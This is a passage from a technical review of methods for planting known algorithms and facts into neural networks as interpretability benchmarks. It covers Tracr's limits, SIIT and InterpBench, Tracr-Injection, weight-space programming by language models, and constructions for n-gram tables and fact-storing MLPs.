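Longer inputs would also strain Tracr's method of counting, because the fractions 1/(1 + w) that its heads output get closer together as the count w rises. Going from w to w + 1 lowers the output by a proportion of

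(1/(1 + w) − 1/(2 + w)) ÷ 1/(1 + w) = 1/(w + 2).

At a count of 2 this is a quarter, but at a count of 198 it is only half a percent.

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers in this format differ by between 1/256 and 1/128 of their size. Counts of 189 and 190 are the first that the MLP layer cannot distinguish, because the head should output 1/190 and 1/191 but bfloat16 rounds both to 172/32,768. Around a count of 500, about four neighbouring counts round to the same number.

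In 32-bit precision, the same problem begins only when counts reach the millions. Compiled models that count over thousands of tokens would therefore need higher precision or another way of storing counts. Neither format has this problem at TracrBench's maximum length of 10.

Attention itself remains sharp enough on much longer inputs. The gap of 100 between the scores of selected and unselected positions is the default value of a setting called the inverse temperature. After softmax, an unselected position gets e^−100 times the weight of a selected one, or about 4 × 10^−44. Even a million unselected positions together would get almost no attention. If the inverse temperature were 10, a thousand unselected positions would take about 4% of the attention from a single selected one.

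The margin is smaller when no position qualifies, because the beginning-of-sequence marker's score is only 50. Even then, a million other positions would together get about 2 × 10^−16 of the marker's weight.

### Combining two selectors

RASP lets a programmer combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not". Weiss and colleagues use this to sort lists with repeated numbers. Their selector links each number to every number that is smaller, or that is equal and comes earlier in the list. Tracr does not accept this selector.

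"Not" is simple, since the programmer can reverse the condition. The other two depend on how the selectors' scores combine. Suppose one selector tests condition A and another tests condition B, and each gives a score of 1 for yes and 0 for no before scaling. The natural way to combine them in one head is to add their scores.

| Conditions that a position meets | Sum | Score after scaling by 100 |
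|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 200 |
| Only A | 1 | 100 |
| Only B | 1 | 100 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

This works for "and". If the beginning-of-sequence marker scores 150, positions that meet both conditions score higher and all others score lower. The head then attends equally to the positions that meet both, or to the marker if there are none.

It does not work for "or", which should give equal attention to all positions that meet A, B or both (the first three rows). A position that meets both conditions gets e^100 times the weight of one that meets only one, so when any position meets both, the head gives almost no attention to those that meet only one.

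Choosing different scores doesn't help. Tracr stores the variables for A and B in separate dimensions, so for a given query, a position's score is the sum of a part from A's variable and a part from B's. Positions that meet both conditions must have the same score as positions that meet only A, so B's part must be the same whether or not a position meets B. By the same reasoning, A's part must be the same whether or not a position meets A. A position that meets neither condition therefore gets the same score, and the head selects everything.

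Lindner and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Lemma F.1. If two selectors read separately stored variables, no single head can implement their "or" unless the selectors satisfy very restrictive conditions. The proof does not cover cases where certain values can never occur together. For example, if no position can meet both A and B, the sums are always 0 or 1, and a marker with a score of 50 makes the head compute "or" correctly.

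The released compiler can combine two selectors only when both use the same keys and the same queries, so that one table can hold the combined condition. It does not support "and" more generally, even though weights that would implement it exist. In an online discussion of the paper, Lindner and colleagues agreed with a reader that this support should be fairly easy to add.

### The product-variable workaround

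A programmer who needs an "or" can merge the two keys into one variable and the two queries into another, then use a single selector to test any condition on the two pairs. This always works, but each merged variable needs one dimension for every combination of values. For a sorting task with 10 possible numbers and 10 positions, a variable that records both the number and its position needs 100 dimensions. With GPT-2's vocabulary and context length, it would need more than 51 million.

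Tracr's own program for sorting lists with duplicates uses as many dimensions as the pair variable would. It adds a small multiple of the index to each number, so that no two entries are equal, and then sorts the adjusted numbers. In a version that Thurnherr and Scheurer print, the list 3, 1, 3 with a maximum length of 3 becomes 3, 1⅓, 3⅔. The adjusted numbers serve as keys in a selector, so they have to be categorical, and each combination of number and position gives a different value that needs its own dimension.

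Lindner and colleagues could have made the compiler create pair variables automatically, but decided against it, partly because of the size and partly because it would break the one-to-one match between selectors in the program and heads in the model. The pairs also require extra MLP layers that the programmer didn't write. The match is useful for a benchmark because a tester can tell from the program what each head should do.

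### Compressing a compiled model

If compiled models are so large because each variable has separate dimensions, letting variables share dimensions could make them smaller. This is called superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Natural models seem to do this, so compression could also make compiled models more realistic.

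Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream for two programs. They inserted a single matrix that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions whenever a layer writes to it, and used the same matrix in reverse whenever a layer reads from it. They trained only this matrix and froze all the other weights. The training penalised wrong outputs and, to preserve the planted algorithm, any difference between each layer's output and that of the same layer in the original model.

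The team could reduce the residual stream for `frac_prevs` from 14 dimensions to as few as 6 without losing performance. In an 8-dimensional version that they examined more closely, the input letter x, the variable `is_x` and the output mostly had their own dimensions. The dimensions for the letters a, b and c had disappeared, which does no harm because the program only distinguishes x from other letters. The indices overlapped, which causes little interference because only one is active at each position. The directions for `is_x` and the letter x also partly overlapped, as they carry nearly the same information.

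Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for reducing dimensions, did not preserve the important variables in this way. It keeps the directions in which the data vary most, whether or not the algorithm uses them.

The second program, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of distinct numbers. It counts how many numbers are no larger than each one, stores the result in a categorical variable, `target_pos`, and uses a second head to move each number to its target position. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original model's. The average cosine similarity between the two models' layer outputs stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

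Lindner and colleagues traced the mismatch to `target_pos`. The original model stores it with one dimension per position, but the compressed model seems to store it as a number in a single dimension. They inferred this from the layer outputs and did not work out how the second head uses the number. Training changed how the model represents the variable, even though only one matrix could change and a penalty was meant to prevent this. The program no longer describes exactly what happens inside the model, so a benchmark cannot use it as an exact answer key.

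The team also thought such mismatches could be useful, since they might show which codes networks tend to use when more than one would work. Other work has found that trained language models often represent numbers with continuous codes instead of one dimension per value. Compression makes a benchmark model smaller and perhaps more natural, but its designers then have to check again that it still contains the algorithm they planted.

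### Which limits a better compiler could remove

Lindner and colleagues think that future versions could overcome many of Tracr's limits, and they suggest a remedy for most of them.

| Limit | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| Programs give definite outputs, whereas language models give probabilities for the next token | Extend RASP to probabilistic computation |
| Attention is yes-or-no | Allow numerical attention patterns, as Weiss and colleagues discuss |
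| Every variable occupies its own dimensions in all layers | Improve the compression method |
| Models can have more layers than they need | Assign operations to layers with an optimisation program |
| The compiler builds each layer from hand-designed matrices | Train the layers separately, then assemble them |
| Each dimension has a readable meaning | Rotate the axes of the residual stream, or compress it |

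Several other limits described above look removable. A compiler could support "and", average numbers other than 0 and 1, or store counts in a form that survives low precision. ALTA already replaces complete tables of value combinations with short lists of rules. The obstacle to "or" is mathematical, but it applies only to a single head that reads separately stored variables, and a compiler can get around it with more dimensions or layers.

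Some of these remedies would make the benchmark less useful. Trained layers and compression both reintroduce training, so the model may no longer implement the program. Rotating the axes is safer because it leaves the computation unchanged and only makes the variables harder to read off.

Lindner and colleagues regard other limits as inherent in compiling. Compiled models will always be simpler and easier to interpret than natural ones, and they are more likely to fit researchers' existing ideas about how transformers work. This simplicity could inflate an interpretability method's score. Conversely, a method might fail on compiled models because it depends on features that only natural models have. Even with a better compiler, someone would still have to write the program, and Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model.

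## Which algorithms can be trained or written into a network

Most of Tracr's limits arise because it has to build every weight from a formula. Training needs no formula, because a researcher can specify what certain parts of a network should compute and then use gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce errors, to find weights that compute it. Gupta and colleagues made the InterpBench models this way, using SIIT, which relies on a test of whether a part of a network computes what the specification requires.

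### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces the activation of one part with the activation it has on another input, the source. The researcher then compares the output with what the specification predicts.

In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) use the sum of three numbers, a + b + c, to show how an intervention can distinguish two networks that both add correctly on ordinary inputs. In the intended algorithm, an attention head computes a + b and a later layer adds c. If the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 7, the head should compute 9 on the source, so putting that activation into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. If the head instead computes b + c, its value on the source is 12, and the network outputs 1 +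 12 = 13 after the intervention.

SIIT turns this test into a training signal. Write H for the specification, which is a small program that can run on its own, and N for the transformer in training. Let swap(M, b, s, V) be the output of M on base b when V takes its value from source s, and let y be the correct output for b. The three losses are then:

```
behaviour   = Loss( N(b),  y )
interchange = Loss( swap(N, b, s, parts assigned to V),  swap(H, b, s, V) )
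strictness  = Loss( swap(N, b, s, U),  y )
```

The behaviour loss trains the network on correct answers in the usual way. In the interchange loss, V is a variable in the specification, and swapping its value must have exactly the same effect on the network as on the specification. In the strictness loss, U is a part of the network that has no role in the specification, so swapping it should change nothing. `Loss` is cross-entropy when the output is a category and squared error when it is a number.

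For each pair of inputs, training picks a random V and a random U and adjusts the weights three times, once for each loss. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until each one passed every interchange and strictness test on inputs held back from training.

### Why the strictness loss is needed

An earlier method, Interchange Intervention Training, used only the first two losses. Gupta and colleagues use a three-node network to show how this can go wrong. The network should compute 3x + 2, and only one of its nodes belongs to the circuit. One way to fill in their example is to let node A compute 3x + 2, node B compute x and node C compute −x, with A + B + C as the output. The table uses x = 1 as the base input and x = 4 as the source input.

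| Node from the source | A + B + C | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 |
| C | 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 | 5 |

The older method tests only the first two rows, and the network passes both. But B and C do affect the output, and their effects cancel only when they receive the same input. The answer key would list only A, so a circuit discovery method that correctly detected B's effect would score lower for it.

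In practice, too, models trained without the strictness loss passed the interchange tests, but parts outside their circuits often had large effects. With the strictness loss, swapping any single outside part changed at most 1% of outputs in 14 of the 16 main models. The worst case was 9%, in the model for `frac_prevs`. The guarantee covers only inputs like those in training, and an outside part may still add a constant to the output.

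### What an algorithm needs

SIIT doesn't depend on how the specification computes its variables, so H could average arbitrary numbers or weight positions unequally, neither of which Tracr allows. However, the losses impose other conditions.

The algorithm must have intermediate variables that a researcher can name, because the interchange loss works by swapping their values. If the specification has only one step, swapping that step just produces the source's answer, which doesn't show how the network computed it. The method therefore can't be used for skills that nobody can break into steps.

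The specification must also give a correct output for every combination of values that a swap can produce, including combinations that no real input has. For example, the earlier bracket-counting program accepts at most 10 characters, but swapping the closing count from a source with seven closing brackets into a base with eight opening brackets produces the pair 8 and 7, which would need 15 characters. Tracr's lookup tables cover such pairs, so the entries that were wasteful in a compiled model are useful here.

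Finally, each variable must correspond to whole components. InterpBench assigns each attention head in the Tracr model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each MLP layer to the MLP layer at the same depth. If one MLP layer computes two variables, a swap exchanges both at once, and training cannot separate them. SIIT also doesn't control whether a head works through where it attends, what it copies, or both, so Gupta and colleagues score circuit discovery methods on whole heads.

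Gradient descent must then find weights that satisfy all three losses. Supervising intermediate steps may help, as feedback on every connection did in Altabaa and colleagues' graph task, but it does not make every algorithm learnable.

### Numerical outputs

SIIT works less well on algorithms that output a number. Gupta and colleagues tested their models by mean ablation, which replaces a part's activation with its average over many inputs and so removes its information about the current input. They ablated everything outside the circuit at once. If the circuit alone computed the output, accuracy would stay at 100%.

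Two of the 16 main models output numbers. The accuracy of one, `frac_prevs`, fell to 0.0. The accuracy of the other, which subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, fell to 0.525. The 14 models that output categories scored between 0.63 and 1.0, and the lowest score came from a model that only has to return its input unchanged.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A numerical output counts as changed if it moves by 0.05 or more, but a categorical output counts as changed only if a different option gets the highest score, so all the scores can shift without loss of accuracy. Gupta and colleagues therefore expected numerical tasks to be more sensitive. They add that ablating many parts at once can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use, and they expect the same in realistic models.

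The circuit alone does not compute `frac_prevs` accurately, although Tracr can plant the same program almost exactly. The circuit's accuracy is 28.9% with a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% with 0.25 and 98.9% with 0.5. The two higher figures are weak evidence because the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.25, an answer of 0.5 can count as correct when the true value is 0.25, and a model that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5.

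The training procedure may explain this. The strictness loss for these models swapped one outside part at a time, so small effects that were harmless separately could still add up. Anders and Garriga-Alonso worried that two outside parts might back each other up when training disturbed only one of them, so they gave each outside part a 50% chance of being swapped at every step. They also combined the three losses into a single update. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 models they added later. One of these, a version of `frac_prevs` for longer inputs, passes 99.98% of the strictness tests. However, those tests use swapped activations, and the earlier model also did well on them but failed under mean ablation.

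### A circuit from a language model, and several tasks at once

One InterpBench model has a circuit that nobody wrote in RASP. Its task is indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom came in, Tom gave the key to" with "Anna". Other researchers had worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this, and Gupta and colleagues coded a simplified version of that explanation as the specification. It has three steps:

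1. A duplicate token head finds the first position of a token that occurs twice, here "Tom", or returns −1 if there is none.
2. An S-inhibition head copies the token from that position.
3. A name mover head raises the scores of all names except that one.

The transformer has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. The team applied the interchange and strictness losses to the last token only, with ten times the weight of the ordinary loss on the other tokens. In the finished model, swapping a part of the circuit changed the output in 48–100% of cases, and swapping any other part did so in at most 0.1%.

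GPT-2 small has a much less clear separation between components inside and outside the circuit. Swapping a component of the hand-found circuit changed the answer in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for other components. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, whose status is unclear. Some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it.

The planted version therefore shows that SIIT can go beyond RASP, but it implements researchers' account of GPT-2 rather than everything GPT-2 does. It is also coarse. Each of the three steps corresponds to an entire layer, so a tester knows which layer finds the duplicate but not which of its four heads does.

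Almost every planted model performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to narrow this gap in 2024. They designed circuits by hand for four simple tasks, two of them about brackets, and trained each circuit into its own transformer to check that the design worked. They then combined circuits in one specification and used SIIT to train them into one model. The circuits shared MLP layers but had separate attention heads.

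The pair wanted to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as neurons in natural models often do. They released the models but did not test whether such neurons had formed. Their procedure combines known algorithms and adds no new kind of algorithm, but it would let a benchmark test whether a method can separate two algorithms that share components.

### Distilling programs into GPT-2

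A larger change is to plant the algorithm in a pretrained language model. *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) did this with GPT-2-large and three RASP programs. One adds two numbers, and another counts the letter x in a string. The third checks whether each kind of bracket balances separately, so "[(])" is valid.

They first compiled each program with Tracr. Then they trained GPT-2 on the sum of three losses: one for correct answers to the task, one for staying close to the original model on ordinary web text, and one for matching the compiled model's variables. With h_i for GPT-2's residual stream after layer i, c_i for the compiled model's, and P for a learned matrix that maps the first to the size of the second, the matching loss is the average over layers of

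1 − cos(P h_i, c_i).

It is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. After the last matched layer, training also used activations from another example to replace everything outside the dimensions that P reads, so GPT-2 had to solve the task from the planted variables.

Accuracy reached 99.9% on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition, and the model predicted ordinary text about as well as before. Vergara-Browne and Soto could read the program's variables from the residual stream. Adding noise to the dimensions that hold these variables hurt performance far more than adding noise in random directions, so the model does use them.

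The next test was whether GPT-2 still followed the program on unfamiliar inputs. The table compares this GPT-2 with one fine-tuned without the matching loss.

| Unfamiliar input | With planted program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Counting, only the letter x | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting, three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |
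| Addition, cascading carries | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |

The bracket program seems to have survived the transfer, but the other two did not, at least as general procedures. Compiled programs have a maximum length, so some failures on longer inputs are expected, but that limit does not explain why a program that counts the letter x would fail on strings made only of x.

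Unlike SIIT, the method also leaves open which heads and MLP neurons compute each variable, and determines only which variables the residual stream should hold after each layer. These models are therefore better for testing whether an interpretability method can find variables than whether it can find circuits.

### Networks that language models write

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that large language models can write a network's weights without gradient descent, a practice they named weight-space programming. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rules of simple video games, and it wrote small networks that played them well.

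*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 on the game Breakout, compared with 517 in the original experiment. Astra also succeeded on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not recalling a network from its training data.

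These networks have two hidden layers of 32 units and are not transformers. The original Breakout network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Astra planted a short set of rules for working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues confirmed this by having two language models translate one of the networks back into Python from its weights, without running the network. Both programs' moves matched the network's in all 49,189 game states tested.

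Recognising handwritten digits was much harder because no short set of rules describes what a 9 looks like. Astra's networks got 49.6% right on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0% right, and a trained network of the same design gets 96.7%.

A written network can still be exact, and sometimes this can be proved. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 15 networks from plain descriptions and proved 12 of them correct for every input in a stated range. The tasks include validating card numbers, detecting check in chess and finding distances in a maze. One of the 12, which computes the day of the week, was off by one day on every date until the team corrected one constant.

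Such proofs are feasible because the weights are mostly small whole numbers or simple binary fractions. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2^24, about 16.8 million, exactly. If the sums inside a network stay below this limit, measured in units of their smallest fraction, no rounding occurs, so checking every input amounts to a proof. The analysis also shows where a network stops working. The shortest-path network, for example, is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong beyond it.

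The proofs cover what the networks output but not how they compute it, which is known from the program that the language model wrote to set the weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention test beds with a known answer as one use for these networks. Goworek and colleagues suggest the same use but note that someone would still have to show that such networks are relevant to trained ones.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests AI agents on 42 tasks, six of which involve writing weights without training. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.863 on those six, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.829, and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0. No model scored above 0.571 on repairing faulty networks, and Marasini and colleagues conclude that AI agents cannot yet patch language models.

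In the best-known edit to a language model, Takehi and colleagues had Astra change 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This edit did not plant an algorithm. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that the original model got stuck repeating itself and ran out of space on 93% of the questions, which Astra's edit reduced to 33%. On another small model that rarely gets stuck, Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematics score. The evidence for the original post's eight experiments also varies in strength. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that some cover thousands of trials and others only three or four correct answers on toy problems.

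### Writing exact circuits into language models

Two other projects from the same month did add new algorithms to language models. Tracr's own constructions would not work in those models because, as Sah explains, they rely on constant terms in the MLP layers, absolute positions and variables that keep their scale. Many current models lack the first two and rescale the residual stream before each layer by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold.

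Sah solves this by storing a reference value r next to each variable x. Rescaling multiplies both by the same unknown factor, so the ratio x/r stays the same, and Sah designed MLP weights that recover it. The circuit gets its own new dimensions, as in Tracr. For Qwen 3.5 4B, this adds 2,555 dimensions to the original 2,560.

The planted circuits add, subtract and multiply numbers of up to six digits, though products can't exceed a size limit. On 1,200 problems in 16-bit precision, Qwen was right every time and IBM's Granite 4.2 3B was right on 99.17%. Running the circuit in 32-bit precision removed Granite's errors. Sah also compiled the majority and parity functions for five bits, both with perfect accuracy.

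Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, used an AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 to write algorithms into Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The agent could add attention heads and MLP neurons, behind gates that stay at exactly zero unless a particular kind of prompt appears. It could run the model only 50 times, with up to 512 prompts each time, and never saw the test questions. For some tasks it also had a manual of designs that had worked before. The agent had more freedom to edit the model than WeightBench allows, since that benchmark penalises large edits, and this may explain why it succeeded where WeightBench's agents mostly failed.

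In the first stage, the agent wrote addition into two sizes of Qwen2.5. All ten attempts produced a model that solved every test problem with up to 30 digits, although the agent could try only 12 digits itself. One of these circuits works as follows:

1. A head checks that the prompt has the expected wording.
2. Other heads measure the length of the numbers and record it as an angle of rotation, the form in which the model already encodes positions.
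3. Heads in the next layer use this angle to fetch the two digits that belong in the current column.
4. Two further layers work out whether a carry arrives from the columns to the right.
5. The last layer adds the digits and the carry and writes the final digit of the result.

The fourth step is not fully general, because the circuit looks back over a limited number of columns. In 99,999,999 + 1, the carry from the last column must pass through seven columns whose digits each add up to 9. According to the reports on the ten circuits, runs of five to eight such columns can cause errors. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so only about one random 30-digit problem in 4,000 contains a run of five. The test had 100 random problems of each length, too few to expose the flaw, so a perfect score on it is weaker evidence than a proof.

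The agent then wrote circuits for multiplication of up to 20 digits and for several tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In one task, people swap objects and the model must work out who ends up with what. The circuits planted in Qwen averaged over 99% accuracy, while the original model was close to guessing. In another task, people claim that others lie or tell the truth, and the planted circuit computes parity by checking whether the number of words for lying is even.

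In this second stage, 5 of the 50 sessions reached a 12-hour limit without a result, and 4 of the 45 finished circuits had small side effects. Models that combined the best circuits predicted exactly the same probabilities as before on about a million tokens of unrelated text.

### A wider range of algorithms, or only new hosts

Every task of limited length already has a RASP program, because a lookup table can be written as one. Other ways of planting can therefore widen the choice only by offering different mechanisms or programs of practical size, which they do to some extent. The circuit for 20-digit multiplication in Qwen has 100 heads and 6,252 neurons, far fewer than any table of the answers would need. Recording a length as an angle is a mechanism that Tracr does not offer, since it gives each value its own dimension. SIIT could accept graded attention or other operations that RASP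 lacks, although nearly all of InterpBench's models still started as RASP programs.

All of these algorithms are nonetheless procedures that a person or a language model could state in full beforehand. Astra's weak digit recogniser suggests that a network may perform poorly when the procedure can't be stated this way. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, also found that facts written into transformers fared poorly on school science questions.

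The host model has changed more than the algorithms have. A circuit planted in Qwen sits among everything else the model does, so a method has to find it in realistic surroundings. However, the answer key is less complete, because whatever the original model used for the task is still in the network. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B already solves about 64% of additions with up to 12 digits, so a method that reports components outside the planted circuit may be right on these sums. From 17 digits on, the original model solves at most 2% of the problems, so the planted circuit must account for nearly all of the modified model's correct answers.

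## Planting facts and statistical regularities

Much of what a language model learns from data is statistical knowledge, meaning a large collection of facts or graded regularities that no short program states. For example, no rule implies that Lima is the capital of Peru, or that people say "strong tea" far more often than "powerful tea".

### Probabilities, facts and weak cues

Language models output probabilities, store many arbitrary facts and weigh many weak cues against each other. A network can have any one of these properties without the others, although people often conflate them. The "known answer" is different for each property.

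A network can output probabilities without having learned anything from data. If it gives heads and tails a probability of one half each after every input, a one-line program describes it completely. The known answer consists of the correct probabilities and the steps that produce them, and a tester may know the probabilities without knowing the steps.

An arbitrary fact links a key, such as a country, to a value, such as a city, and the other facts don't help predict it. If someone assigns one of 1,000 values at random to each of 1,000 keys, the result takes about 10,000 bits to write down, and a program that outputs it is no shorter on average. The known answer is the list of pairs and where the network stores each one.

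A lookup table for such facts is barely an algorithm. Its procedure (find the key, return the value) is short and the same for every table, so tables differ only in their contents. A planted table can therefore test only whether an interpretability method finds where the facts are stored and which entry an input uses.

Graded evidence consists of many weak cues that add up. No single word settles whether a film review is positive, but ten independent cues that each multiply the odds by 1.5 turn even odds into about 58 to 1. The known answer for such a task is a weight for each cue and the rule for combining them. A table could produce the same results, but it would be far larger and would hide the regularity.

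A task that relies on graded evidence can still have a short program when the weights follow from a formula. Two of the networks that a language model wrote for Bhattacharjee and colleagues are examples. One recovers four bits from seven noisy signals, and the other judges motion from pairs of random-dot images. No rule is always right on either task, so the team compared the networks with the best possible rule for the known noise. The motion network matched that rule, and the four-bit network came close.

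Nobody has such a formula for film reviews. The weights come from data, and if two cues usually occur together, part of one cue's weight can move to the other with little effect on the output, so many sets of weights work about equally well.

### Why compiled programs give a single answer

RASP programs, and therefore Tracr's models, return one definite value at each position. This is not a limit of principle.

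Language models compute their probabilities deterministically too. The last matrix gives each token a score, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a step outside the network draws a token at random. A compiled model could do the same if its program determined which of finitely many situations applied and its last matrix held the logarithm of each token's probability in each situation. Softmax would turn the logarithms for that situation back into probabilities. A probability of zero would require a score of minus infinity, but a large negative number is close enough in practice.

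A compiler can place the numbers from that matrix in a network, but someone has to choose them or estimate them from data, which is harder.

### Planting an n-gram model

An n-gram model predicts the next token from the last n − 1 tokens, called the history, and ignores everything earlier. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that transformers can represent every such model exactly. For a history of two tokens, their main construction has three steps:

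1. One attention head copies the last token and another copies the token before it.
2. An MLP has one hidden unit for each possible history, which is active only if both tokens match. It uses the same kind of unit as Tracr's lookups on two variables.
3. The output matrix has one column per history, which holds the log-probability of every possible next token.

The construction represents position t as the unit vector (√(1/t), √(1 − 1/t)), so heads can find positions using dot products. The dot product of two unit vectors is largest when they are equal. A head that looks one step back compares the query's vector for t with the vector for s + 1 at each earlier position s, so the score is highest at s = t − 1.

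The probabilities are exact if each head puts all its attention on the highest-scoring position. Svete and Cotterell also prove a version for sparse attention, which can give a position exactly zero weight, but they don't prove one for softmax. They conjecture that softmax transformers can approximate these models if the average string length is finite. On short inputs, a large gap between scores, like the one in Tracr, would make the error from softmax negligible.

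The construction saves no space, because the output matrix has one weight for every probability in the table. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a history of two tokens would require about 127 trillion weights. A smaller matrix is possible only if the table has regularities that fewer dimensions can reproduce.

Quite different circuits can implement the same table. Svete and Cotterell replace the n − 1 heads with n − 1 layers of one head each, where every layer passes tokens one position further along. In another circuit, a single head in a single layer packs the whole history into one vector, and a deeper MLP unpacks it. They conclude that standard checks of individual components, such as where the heads attend, can't determine whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model. They don't suggest that trained models use any of these circuits.

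### The same table with shared structure

A small table shows what happens to the answer key when a network no longer stores each row separately. Suppose the only tokens are a and b, and the probability of b depends on the last two tokens.

| Last two tokens | Probability that b comes next | Odds of b | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a | 0.2 | 1/4 | −1.386 |
| b a | 0.4 | 2/3 | −0.405 |
| a b | 0.6 | 3/2 | 0.405 |
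| b b | 0.8 | 4 | 1.386 |

In the planted version, two heads copy the last two tokens and an MLP has four hidden units, one per row. Token a always gets a score of 0, and the active unit gives b the log-odds in the last column, so softmax produces the probabilities in the table. This construction provides a complete answer key. If a tester switches off the unit for "a b", the probability after "a b" becomes 0.5 and the other three rows stay the same. The tester can instead raise that probability from 0.6 to 0.9 by changing one weight, again without affecting the other rows.

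But this table has a pattern. A b in the last position multiplies the odds by 6, and a b in the position before it multiplies them by 8/3. A network can therefore compute the score of b as

−1.386 + 0.981 × (1 if the earlier token is b) + 1.792 × (1 if the last token is b).

The second network produces the same probabilities as the first for every input, up to rounding, with three numbers instead of four and no hidden units. No part of it stores the row for "a b". If a tester raises the last weight until the probability after "a b" is 0.9, the probability after "b b" also rises, from 0.8 to 0.96. A circuit discovery method that reported four separate entries would be right only about the first network.

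If a researcher had written the three weights by hand, they would just be a different answer key, but training creates a difficulty. A network with both the four row units and the three shared weights has seven adjustable numbers to produce four probabilities, so infinitely many settings give exactly the same outputs, and training may end at any mixture of rows and shared weights. It could also end at a different computation, because the probabilities happen to equal 0.2, plus 0.2 for an earlier b, plus 0.4 for a b in the last position. A researcher who generated the training data still knows every correct probability, but not how the trained network computes it.

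Shared structure matters more as tables grow. With ten tokens, a full table for two-token histories has 900 free parameters, while a model that adds one contribution from each of the two tokens has 171. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) draws this distinction between arbitrary n-gram tables and "representation-based" ones, which compute the probabilities from a representation of the history. Only arbitrary tables require a separate entry for each history, and many histories in natural language resemble each other.

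### Storing facts in MLP layers

Facts raise the same issue, even though each one is arbitrary. When Ok and Lee let language models design their own networks for science questions, the models put each fact in its own row of a sparse table. Removing one line the models wrote changed only 0.5 to 1.8 of the 3,530 test answers on average. The same facts gave worse results in a transformer, probably because its keys overlap, so recalling one fact partly recalls others.

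*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) showed how to plant facts compactly despite such overlaps. Every key and value has a vector of d numbers. An MLP stores a set of facts if, for each key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value's vector than with any other value's.

A counting argument gives the minimum size. K keys, each with V possible values, allow V^K different sets of facts, and each set needs different weights. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must therefore grow at least in proportion to K log V. By this measure, a fact with a million possible values needs twice as many parameters as one with a thousand. Giving each fact its own hidden unit takes a number of parameters per fact proportional to the vector length d, which is far above the minimum when d is large.

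The construction uses a gated MLP, which multiplies the results of two first-layer matrices together, and it needs no gradient descent:

1. It assigns each value a short code of m numbers by projecting the value's ideal output vector in random directions. The code can be short because random projections roughly preserve dot products, so m only has to grow with log V.
2. It fills one of the first-layer matrices with random numbers and solves a system of linear equations for the other, so that every key produces its value's code exactly.
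3. A final linear step expands the code back to d numbers.

The construction takes about 2m parameters per fact, which matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor if the value vectors are well separated. In tests that required perfect recall of random pairings, it needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the best earlier construction. MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer parameters than the new construction. Keeping its design but training its parts reduced this gap to a factor of about 4, so training finds a denser way to store facts than any known hand-written construction.

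The team also put these MLPs into one-layer transformers, which had to find a key among irrelevant tokens and return its value. To check that a transformer used its MLP, they replaced it with one that stored different facts and tested whether the answers changed accordingly. Accuracy exceeded 99%, but only after the team made the architecture less natural, for example by removing the residual connections and fixing two of the attention matrices so that they passed information on unchanged.

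Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler construction and explained why some stored facts are hard to use. Both first-layer matrices, A and G, are random. For a key k, the hidden layer computes φ(k) = Ak ⊙ Gk, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The second matrix is a sum with one term for each fact:

B = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + … + v_Fφ(k_F)ᵀ.

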